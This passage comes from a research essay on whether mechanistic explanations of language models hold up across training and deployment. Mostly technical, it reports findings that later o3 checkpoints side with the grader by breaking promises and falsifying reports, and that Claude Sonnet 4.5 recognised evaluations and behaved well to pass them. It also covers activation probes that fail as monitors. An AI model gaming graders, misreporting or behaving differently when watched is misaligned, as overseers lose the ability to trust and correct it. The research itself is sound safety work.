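Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the wrapper rate. If steering had only raised the wrapper rate to 0.600, leaving lenient accuracy at 0.275, strict accuracy would have been about 0.165. Most of the gain therefore came from putting answers in a form the grader accepted rather than from finding more correct answers.

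Du and colleagues say that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from reinforcement learning, but they don't show how they calculated this. The strict accuracies in the table give

(0.192 − 0.050) / (0.175 − 0.050) = 1.14,

or 114%. The wrapper rates give 115%. These percentages are imprecise, because the reported intervals fit a test of only 120 problems, of which the three models got 6, 23 and 21 right. The steering result is also the best of four strengths. At the highest strength, the model got nothing right.

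The features probably affect more than the wrapper. Steering this close to the output could work just by making the wrapper's tokens more likely, but performance got worse when the researchers raised those tokens' logits directly.

### Whether training added any reasoning

A separate experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B tested whether reinforcement learning had given the model new abilities. Du and colleagues found 29 school-level word problems that the model got wrong before training, when it always picked its most likely token, but got right after training. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved all 29 problems at least once, and 23.5% of its answers were correct on average.

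Training had therefore made successful answers more likely, at least on these problems. But solving a problem once in 64 attempts is an easy test. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would pass it 47% of the time. Raising the chance per attempt from 1% to nearly 100% would be a large change in practice, even if nothing in the final answer was new.

Prompting gave a similar result on easy problems. When the prompt included worked examples, a base model's accuracy on the word problems rose from 0.396 to 0.748, nearly the 0.760 it reached after reinforcement learning. On harder competition problems, examples raised accuracy only from 0.360 to 0.452, while training raised it to 0.614. Training that seems to change only the format on one set of problems may therefore do more on another.

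Performance plateaued early because the learning rate was falling. After 2,000 further steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model in the same comparison. This suggests a real gain in reasoning, though on 120 problems it would amount to only 13 more correct answers. An explanation based on the first 600 steps, that training teaches the model to format its answers, would have been mostly right about those steps but incomplete about the next 2,000.

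The researchers also identified a group of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on the word problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a group of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. Yet setting the arithmetic features to high values in the base model recovered only 0.06 of a gain of about 0.34. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. They mattered in both models, but holding them at fixed values couldn't reproduce how the trained model used them over the course of an answer.

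### Few changed weights, in every layer

Reinforcement learning also seems to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which in the paper includes preference optimisation, left 68.5 to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained directly from a base model, still shared 86% of its weights with that base model after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

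A circuit could still change a lot, because the updates were spread across nearly every weight matrix in every layer. If training changes 5% of the weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and spreads the changes evenly, each row contains about 205 changed weights, so every output of the matrix can change. The updates were also almost full-rank, so they were not confined to a few directions in the activations.

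Some weights may have stayed the same only because of rounding. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller updates can disappear when the developer saves the model. A lower learning rate would therefore make fewer weights appear to change, whatever the objective. But the weights that did change seem to account for nearly all of training's effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and allowed only those weights to change, they got almost the same models, with test scores at least as high.

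Activations also changed less under reinforcement learning than under distillation. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints from Tsatsos's study, activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the change was only 0.6 to 1.8% of the activation's length. For the distilled models, the similarity was 0.79 to 0.96. However, these measurements were taken at the ends of short prompts about safe and unsafe subjects, so they don't show how activations differ while a model works through a long mathematics problem.

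### Old directions with new effects

Fine-tuning can give a new role to a direction that already exists in the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. This made the reasoning model backtrack more, but adding the same direction to the base model did not increase backtracking there.

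A researcher who had steered the base model along this direction would have correctly concluded that it didn't cause backtracking. That conclusion became false after fine-tuning, even though the direction was still there. Matching features by direction would have missed the change, which was in how the rest of the network responded to the direction. Ward and colleagues think several such directions may work together.

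Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from reusing abilities like these. They compared four models trained by reinforcement learning, four distilled by supervised fine-tuning, and QwQ-32B, whose developers used both methods. For each one they built a hybrid of the reasoning model and its base model:

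1. A small SAE sorts the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind, the researchers train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.
3. The base model writes the answer. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activations and picks which vector to add to the base model's.

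They then calculated

share recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy).

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, across three sets of mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning, but that average seems to include QwQ-32B. The four distilled models alone average about 8%.

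The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model scored 61% on the competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95.8%, and distillation raised it to 97.5%. The hybrid reached 81.8% with the reinforcement-learning model but only 66.4% with the distilled one. The two models' final accuracies differ by only 1.7 points, so they don't explain this gap.

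The choice of vectors mattered. In the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning, replacing them with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. But the hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token, so it isn't a base model reasoning on its own. A low score doesn't prove that distillation created new mechanisms, because the distilled models disagreed with their base models more often, and 5 to 15 vectors may be too few to capture a larger change. Venhoff and colleagues accept that better vectors might recover more.

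### The model's own answers and a teacher's answers

These comparisons change both the training objective and the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, whereas distillation trains it on answers from a stronger model. The source of the text may matter more than the objective.

The loss function suggests why. When training raises the probability p of a token, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about ten times as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9. Text from another model contains more tokens that the model being trained finds unlikely, so training on it produces larger gradients on the weights. Reinforcement learning multiplies the same gradient by a number that depends on the reward, but the tokens it trains on are mostly ones the model was already likely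 to write.

Experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest that training on text close to what the model would write itself is a primary cause of sparse updates, while the KL penalty has little influence. They found sparse updates after a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model generates many answers and then trains on the good ones. This method applies a supervised loss to text the model wrote itself.

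The developers of QwQ-32B fine-tuned it on reasoning demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Its hybrid recovered about 20% of the gap, close to the result for the distilled model of the same size. A claim that a circuit is "structural for reinforcement learning" may therefore fail if developers first fine-tune the model on a teacher's answers. This supports counting the training data, as well as the objective, as part of the policy in the Lucas analogy.

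### Refusal under three objectives

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closer to changing only the objective. They taught three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests by three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset.
- **Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning**, which adds an explanation of why a request is safe or harmful before the answer.
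- **ORPO**, a form of preference optimisation.

They calculated a refusal direction for each resulting model from harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, training shifted this direction away from the base model's, and the new direction differed across the three training methods. The directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

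In most layers, these differences are larger than the noise from the choice of prompts. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new estimate of a model's refusal direction usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original. In the late layers of Gemma, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO had a similarity of only 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees. But the study had no control directions for comparison. Tsatsos found that distillation rotated directions unrelated to safety about as much as the safety direction, so part of the divergence may have nothing to do with refusal.

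The researchers then used activation patching to measure individual components. They patched outputs from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one, and calculated

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful),

where L is the logit of the likeliest refusing token minus that of the likeliest complying token. Suppose L is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers L from 4 to 1, its effect is 0.3, so it normally supports refusal. If patching raises L to 7, the effect is −0.3, so it normally works against refusal.

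In Llama, the methods gave different components the leading role:

| Training method | Effect of attention head 25 | Leading component |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.33 | Head 25, layer 30 |
| With reasoning | −0.20 | MLP block, layer 31 (+0.90) |
| ORPO | −0.15 | MLP block, layer 29, with effects spread over several MLP blocks |

Head 25 works against refusal under all three training methods, so that finding is structural in this small test, but the head has the largest effect on refusal under only one of them. A researcher who studied the model trained with plain supervised fine-tuning and assumed the other two worked the same way would have overestimated the head's effect by a factor of about two and missed the most important component in the model trained with reasoning.

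Training with reasoning also produced unusual mechanisms in the other two families, but the mechanisms differed. The MLP block with the largest effect supported refusal in Llama (+0.90) and worked against it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36). Nguyen and colleagues describe a type of circuit, largely independent of architecture, in which MLP blocks dominate and differ widely in their effects. This description is too general to predict which block will matter in a fourth model, or whether that block will support refusal or work against it.

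The timing of the refusal decision may also explain some of the difference. After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen consistently wrote out their reasoning before answering. At the end of the prompt, they may have been preparing to reason, while the other versions were preparing to refuse. Llama often refused direct requests without any visible reasoning, so timing can't explain all of the difference.

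### How closely the refusal models were matched

The comparison between plain supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuning with reasoning is better controlled than the comparisons with ORPO, because both methods used the same 20,000 prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate dataset for it from the safety data, with 11,179 prompts and apparently no ordinary ones. The batch size and number of passes through the data were the same, so ORPO trained for about 260 steps instead of 470. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore reflect the data or the length of training.

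The models also behaved differently after training. On a set of harmful requests that included several kinds of jailbreak, Llama gave a harmful answer 34.3% of the time after plain supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning, and 1.2% after ORPO. Models that refuse at different rates would probably have somewhat different component effects even if they were trained with the same objective. Comparing checkpoints with equal refusal rates would help separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the refusal rate.

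Each model also appears to have been trained only once with each method. The leading components in Llama were fairly stable when the prompts were resampled, but this doesn't show whether a second training run with a different random seed would produce them again. Training several copies of each model with each method would show how much the components vary between runs.

The effect of interventions also varied with the training objective. In Gemma, steering towards refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest reduced the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 points after plain supervised fine-tuning. The layers differed slightly between the two models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Still, a steering method tested on one model may not bring the same benefit in a model trained differently.

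### Later checkpoints side with the grader

Reinforcement learning may change a model's aims even though it makes only small internal changes, as a study of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 suggests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes the grader rewards. These usually coincide during training, so ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one the model is pursuing.

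The researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and the company's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences were reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite.

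Both copies read about a disagreement, so a positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Stating the claim in the prompt might not work, because the model could disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

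| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

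The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 kinds of task and four checkpoints. The average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. However, the growth wasn't uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

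To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but it did poorly for a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three of four tests. The average gap it measured also rose in models trained to cheat on coding tests, from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in another. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, the second model's smaller increase fits the view of the models' creators at Redwood Research that it had taken up cheating less strongly.

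### Can a small internal change carry a large change in disposition?

In principle it can. Suppose an activation has length 100, and training adds a change of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is

100 / √(100² + 2²) = 0.9998,

the same as the lowest figure for the reinforcement-learning checkpoints in Tsatsos's study. Now suppose the change lies along a direction that a later layer uses to choose between two actions, and moves the difference between their logits from −1 to +1. The probability of the second action rises from 27% to 73%. An average over all directions would hardly register the change, but a probe along the right one would.

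Small changes also accumulate over a long answer. If the chance of starting to reason about the grader rises from 0.5% to 2% per sentence, the chance of doing so at least once in 50 sentences rises from 22% to 64%.

A change may also appear only on certain prompts. In one long training run, Du and colleagues' small model learned to respond to its training problems with just an answer in tags, and its average response length fell from 205 tokens to 9. On new problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features were still active. Someone who compared activations only on new problems could have concluded that little had changed.

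Reward-seeking is especially easy to overlook in this way. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's belief about the grader has almost no factual influence, in Haavelmo's terms, so a circuit search would miss the components that represent the grader. To find them, the search would need pairs of prompts or models that differ only in the grader's preferences.

Højmark and colleagues measured o3's behaviour, not its activations, so its internals may have changed greatly between the early and late checkpoints. They do cite internal evidence from other models. Anthropic reported that probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit for reward from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. So at least one related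 change was visible in activations once researchers knew what to look for.

The evidence for small drift also comes mostly from models and training runs far smaller than o3's. Du and colleagues saw similar formatting features grow in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablation experiments on those models were inconclusive. Reasoning gains also depended on how much a model could still improve. They were small in a model already tuned for mathematics and about 10 to 15 percentage points in its base model. Mukherjee and colleagues' result for DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that weight updates can stay sparse over thousands of steps in a very large model, but it doesn't show that the model's features or aims stayed the same. A more direct test would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to several checkpoints of an open model and measure activations on the same prompts. If the grader gap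 grew while average drift stayed small, researchers could look for the few directions responsible for the change.

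## Whether explanations hold on new inputs and in deployment

After a developer releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed while its inputs keep changing. Lucas's argument is weaker when the weights are fixed, but explanations of such models are still never complete. Researchers identify a few dozen attention heads or a single direction, and they usually test the explanation on a few hundred similar prompts.

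### Why fixed weights are not enough

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one obstacle to reading a network like a computer program, even though each weight has the same direct effect in every context. When researchers rewrite a model's weights as connections between features, some large connections join features that never interact on the data. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A researcher has good reason to leave these connections out of a circuit. But if a new kind of prompt activates both features, the connection affects the output, and the circuit is no longer complete.

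Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary result in which a small change to the prompt activated additional mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, when each question included an added sentence saying that the user planned to do harm with the answer. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature, which stopped certain attention heads from attending to the correct option. A circuit based only on the plain questions would have left out this interaction.

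An explanation can also fail on new inputs because the tool used to produce it doesn't generalise to them. For example, a probe may have learned to recognise the style of its training prompts, while the model works the same way as before.

### A known circuit on longer sentences

A circuit can seem to work on new prompts while misdescribing the model, as a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about John giving Mary a drink shows. Earlier researchers had found 26 attention heads in the model that appeared to carry out three steps: find the names in the sentence, rule out any name that appears twice, and output the remaining one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests a prompt with the words "Mary was happy" inserted before John gives the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the three steps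 would rule out both and leave no answer. Yet GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" to "John" with a probability of about 89%.

They ran the old circuit on these prompts, then searched for a new one. The table gives the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", with faithfulness in brackets.

| Prompt | Full model | Old circuit | Refitted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
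| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

The old circuit outperformed the model because of how researchers test circuits. The original prompts repeat only "John", so the old circuit included connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". The test replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, so those heads could not detect that "Mary" was repeated, and the circuit always ruled out "John". In the full model, these heads receive information about both repetitions, and one of the heads that suppress repeated names divided its attention about equally between the two names.

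The refitted circuits used the same 26 heads but added 10 connections to the original 110 for each extra "Mary". The list of heads therefore held on the new inputs, but the three-step algorithm failed. In Pythia-160m, by contrast, the algorithm persisted after some of its heads stopped contributing to it. An algorithm that survives a change in weights can still be wrong about untested inputs.

Nainani and colleagues also found that GPT-2 did better when Mary's name came first, and traced this to an attention head that attends mainly to whichever name appears first. The refitted circuits still left more than a fifth of the model's preference unexplained.

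### Reworded mathematics problems

A circuit can also fail when only the wording changes. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of mistakes in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of five kinds of problem per model, they took a school mathematics problem that the model got wrong and had another AI model write 100 versions with the same solution steps but different names, numbers and settings.

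They then searched for an "error circuit", a small set of rows in the MLP weight matrices whose removal makes the model answer correctly. (Circuits in most other studies are parts whose removal makes a model fail.) The search had three stages:

1. Give every row a switch, and train the switches to make corrected answers more likely without spoiling answers that were already right.
2. Adjust the switches by reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes itself.
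3. Turn rows back on wherever this doesn't reduce accuracy.

Each circuit contained less than 1% of the rows. To test whether the circuits transferred to new wording, Liu and colleagues changed the sentence structure of every problem but kept the names, numbers and solution, and removed the circuit found with the original wording. For two kinds of problem per model, they also repeated the search with the new wording. The table shows the model's accuracy.

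| Model and problem | Original wording, old circuit removed | New wording, nothing removed | New wording, old circuit removed | New wording, refitted circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misleading premise | 93% | 28% | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen, tracking a changing state | 91% | 17% | 25% | 95% |
| Qwen, average without the lowest score | 94% | 3% | 16% | – |
| Qwen, declining groups | 76% | 1% | 18% | – |
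| Qwen, repeated multiplication | 91% | 0% | 23% | – |
| Llama, gap to a target | 95% | 25% | 60% | 94% |
| Llama, scale conversion | 92% | 35% | 53% | – |
| Llama, percentage risk | 95% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama, unit price and total cost | 95% | 42% | 94% | – |
| Llama, fees and change | 94% | 15% | 75% | – |

Removing the old circuit helped in all ten cases, with an average gain of 46 percentage points in Llama and 15 in Qwen. In the four cases with a refit, removing the old circuit achieved 10% and 21% of the refitted circuit's gain in Qwen, and 51% and 94% in Llama. The refits show that removing a small circuit could still repair the errors on the new wording, but in Qwen that circuit was not the old one.

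Circuit size may explain part of the difference between models. Qwen's two refitted circuits contained more than twice as many rows as the originals, while Llama's were only slightly larger. The last stage of the search turns a row back on if leaving it off doesn't help with the original wording. The search therefore discards any row that contributes to the error only under other wordings, because it has no "factual influence" (Haavelmo's term) on the problems as originally worded. Qwen's smaller original circuits may have lost more rows of this kind.

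Rewording alone raised Qwen's accuracy on the misleading-premise problems from 2% to 28%, so the remaining errors may not all have the original cause. The scores on the original wording cover all 100 problems, apparently including the 80 in the training set, so some of the drop may be ordinary overfitting. Comparing scores on the 20 held-out problems in both wordings would separate the effect of wording from overfitting.

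Liu and colleagues compared four of the circuits with random ones of the same size that had gone through the same training. On the original wording, the random circuits averaged at most 13.5% accuracy, compared with at least 90% for the real ones. The same comparison on the new wording would help interpret small gains such as Qwen's 8 points on tracking a changing state, which could be noise in a sample of 100 problems.

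### Probes that learn the style of a dataset

Developers increasingly need monitors that read a model's activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has become more concerned with monitoring because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor in a deployed product has to work on prompts that its developers didn't choose.

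Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for malicious requests on new inputs. They trained each probe on harmless instructions from one dataset and harmful questions from another, using the final layer's activation at the last token. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but caught only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. Probes on larger models didn't reliably do better.

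A new threshold removed most of the false alarms from transferred probes in Shire and Kim's tests, but these failures look harder to fix. Wang and colleagues also ran the probes on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. At the thresholds used, nine of their 14 probes did worse than flagging prompts at random, because they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. One probe on Gemma-3-27b flagged 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones.

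To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless questions, the share flagged fell to 0 to 17%. The probes also relied on alarming words, and flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

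The training data make such mistakes likely. Suppose a probe's score is

score = 3 × style + 1 × harm − 2,

where style is 1 for prompts written like the harmful dataset and 0 otherwise, and harm is 1 for harmful prompts. In training, every harmful prompt scores 2 and every harmless one scores −2, so the probe is perfect. A harmful prompt in another style scores −1, and the probe misses it. A harmless prompt in the harmful dataset's style scores 1 and raises a false alarm.

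This also helps explain why Tsatsos's probes did better. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, where alarming words are less useful as a shortcut. So even if a model has a general representation of harm, a probe may fail on a new dataset because its training data gave it an easier signal to use.

Long inputs cause a separate problem. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 3 on average and all other tokens score 0 on average. A probe that averages over the whole input gives 1.5 if the input has 40 tokens, but only 0.03 if the request is part of a 2,000-token document. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but produces more false alarms on long inputs. If the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one exceeds 3 is about 5% with 40 tokens and 93% with 2,000. A threshold set on short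 prompts can therefore fail on long ones even if the probe scores each token correctly.

### When steering carries over

Steering can have different effects on different prompts even if the direction represents the same concept in all of them. For a small push αv, the change in an output m, such as the logit of refusing minus the logit of complying, is roughly

Δm ≈ α v · ∇m(h),

where ∇m(h) is the gradient of m at the current activation h. The gradient depends on h, so steering generalises only to prompts where the later layers respond to v in a similar way.

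In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect varied a lot, even among prompts from the distribution it came from. Vectors often worked on new prompts too, but for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made them unreliable. An average effect can hide such variation. If a vector raises m by 1 on average and its effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, it lowers m on 31% of prompts.

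Measuring the effect of steering as a change in probability adds another source of variation. A push that raises m by 2 increases the probability of refusal from 50% to 88% on one prompt, but only from 2% to 13% on another. Researchers who compare steering across prompts should therefore report the change in logits as well as the change in behaviour.

Knowing the mechanism can help predict where steering will work. Anthropic steered Claude 3.5 Haiku against the single refusal feature that interacted with the harm features, and accuracy on the 129 questions rose from 48% to 93%. Because that interaction reduces attention to the right answer, the same steering should do little to correct wrong answers to harmless questions. Researchers could test this prediction, but they could not have made it from the accuracy gain alone.

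### Old dictionaries on compressed models

Compression before release also changes a model's weights. One method, pruning, sets some of them to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Another method, Wanda, scores each weight by

score = |weight| × size of the input it multiplies,

where the size is measured over sample text, and removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. It can therefore keep a small weight that acts on a large input.

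In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs from the original models did only slightly worse on the pruned models than newly trained SAEs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares the two pruning methods. The table gives its results for Gemma 3 1B, using an SAE that Gemma's developers had trained on the unpruned model. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, and a perplexity of 100 is as bad as guessing among 100 equally likely tokens.

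| Weights removed | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Active features per token | Model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| 30%, magnitude | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers who prune with Wanda can keep using their old SAEs, at least up to moderate levels of pruning. The reconstruction scores support this, but the perplexities show that Gemma 3 1B no longer worked as a language model with half its weights removed. An SAE can reconstruct a broken model's activations well, so the score doesn't show that the SAE's features still explain anything the model does. A few very large activation entries may also keep the unexplained share low. When the researchers trained their own SAEs on rescaled activations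 from the unpruned model, the unexplained share was 0.367.

Borobia and colleagues also matched features between SAEs trained before and after pruning. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed by Wanda, 67% of features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds matched on fewer than 4% of features. They take this gap as evidence that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But their comparisons across pruning levels use SAEs with the same seed, which probably started from the same random directions, and this may partly explain the high match rate.

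The same problem affects their most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. With 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that rare features depend on more specialised weights. But rare features also receive fewer training updates, so they may have stayed closer to their shared starting point in both SAEs. Matching features across SAEs with different seeds would help distinguish these explanations. The surviving features also had no more effect on the model's output than the others, so the match rate is a poor guide to which parts of an explanation still matter.

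### Training that works only in some contexts

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An explanation of what such training did can therefore be correct in the contexts researchers tested but wrong in others.

Suppose a model cheats on 40% of tasks before alignment training. Afterwards, it cheats on 2% of tasks in ordinary chat but still on 35% when it works as a coding agent. Researchers who compare the two checkpoints on chat prompts may find a new feature that suppresses cheating, and ablation may confirm its effect. Their explanation would be correct for chat, but the feature may be inactive in most coding sessions. Researchers who compared the checkpoints only on coding tasks could conclude that the training had barely changed the model's internals.

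This also weakens some evidence that explanations survive fine-tuning. If a circuit still works on prompts unlike the fine-tuning data, it may be robust, or the training may have had little effect on those prompts. Tests of whether an explanation survives should therefore include prompts on which the model's behaviour clearly changed.

Safety tests can themselves be a narrow context. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and behaved well to pass them. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. An explanation based on those tests alone could have described only how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

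Random samples of real use are a better test, but they can miss rare contexts. If coding sessions make up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 200 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none. An explanation that failed in every coding session would still be right in 99% of conversations. Researchers should therefore sample each important context separately and report the error for each one.

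## Whether explanations can predict what training will change

An explanation that will go out of date can still be useful if researchers can predict how it will change. Many economists responded to Lucas's critique by estimating tastes and technology, then working out which decision rules people would choose under a new policy. Researchers could similarly use a network's old checkpoint and the planned training to forecast which mechanisms will change. A fair test of such a method is whether it predicts the changes in a training run that wasn't used to develop it, because researchers can fit almost any account to a run that has already finished.

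### Predicting shifted features from examples in the prompt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to forecast which SAE features supervised fine-tuning would change. They relied on earlier findings that putting solved examples in a model's prompt often has similar effects to training on them. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the old model on questions from the training data, with and without two of that dataset's worked solutions in the prompt.
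2. List the 100 features whose activity differs most between the two conditions.
3. For each subject on which the model might get better or worse, add five solved questions from that subject to the prompt and measure how much the listed features respond.

The result of the third step is the transferability score,

score = average over questions of Σ (activity with examples − activity without)²,

summed over the 100 listed features. A high score predicts a large change in performance on that subject.

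Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were on the predicted list. Two random lists from this SAE's 28,672 features would share less than one feature on average. Random lists are an easy baseline to beat, though, because some features may vary a lot whenever the prompt changes. Solved examples of equal length from an unrelated task would be a better control. The 100 features that changed most also accounted for only 25% of the total change, so even a perfect list would have missed most of it.

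The table shows how well the score and three baselines correlated with the size of the performance changes on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers 14 subjects.

| Predictor | Needs the fine-tuned model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of features in the subject | No | 0.03 |
| Similarity of the subject to the training data | No | 0.11 |
| Similarity of activations before and after fine-tuning | Yes | 0.61 |
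| Transferability score | No | 0.79 |

The correlation was about as high in Llama and Gemma models, and in Qwen after fine-tuning on code (0.77) or conversations about health (0.71).

These correlations are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues tested the score on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which they could identify only after fine-tuning. If the correlation across many subjects were 0.5 and the changes were normally distributed, keeping only the top and bottom quarters would raise it to about 0.62. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its sign. That mattered little here, because fine-tuning on LIMO lowered performance in nearly every subject, but a developer usually wants to know whether a model will get better or worse.

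The method failed for reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics problems with GRPO, the predicted features overlapped much less with the ones that changed, and the score correlated poorly with performance. The correlation became strong again when they used the features that had actually changed, so the weak step was predicting which features would change. This makes sense if worked solutions in a prompt imitate training on a teacher's answers, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers.

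The list of features was a real forecast of the fine-tuning runs, and it was partly correct. The performance forecast will remain less certain until someone tests it on all 14 subjects or on subjects chosen in advance.

### Persona vectors and persona features

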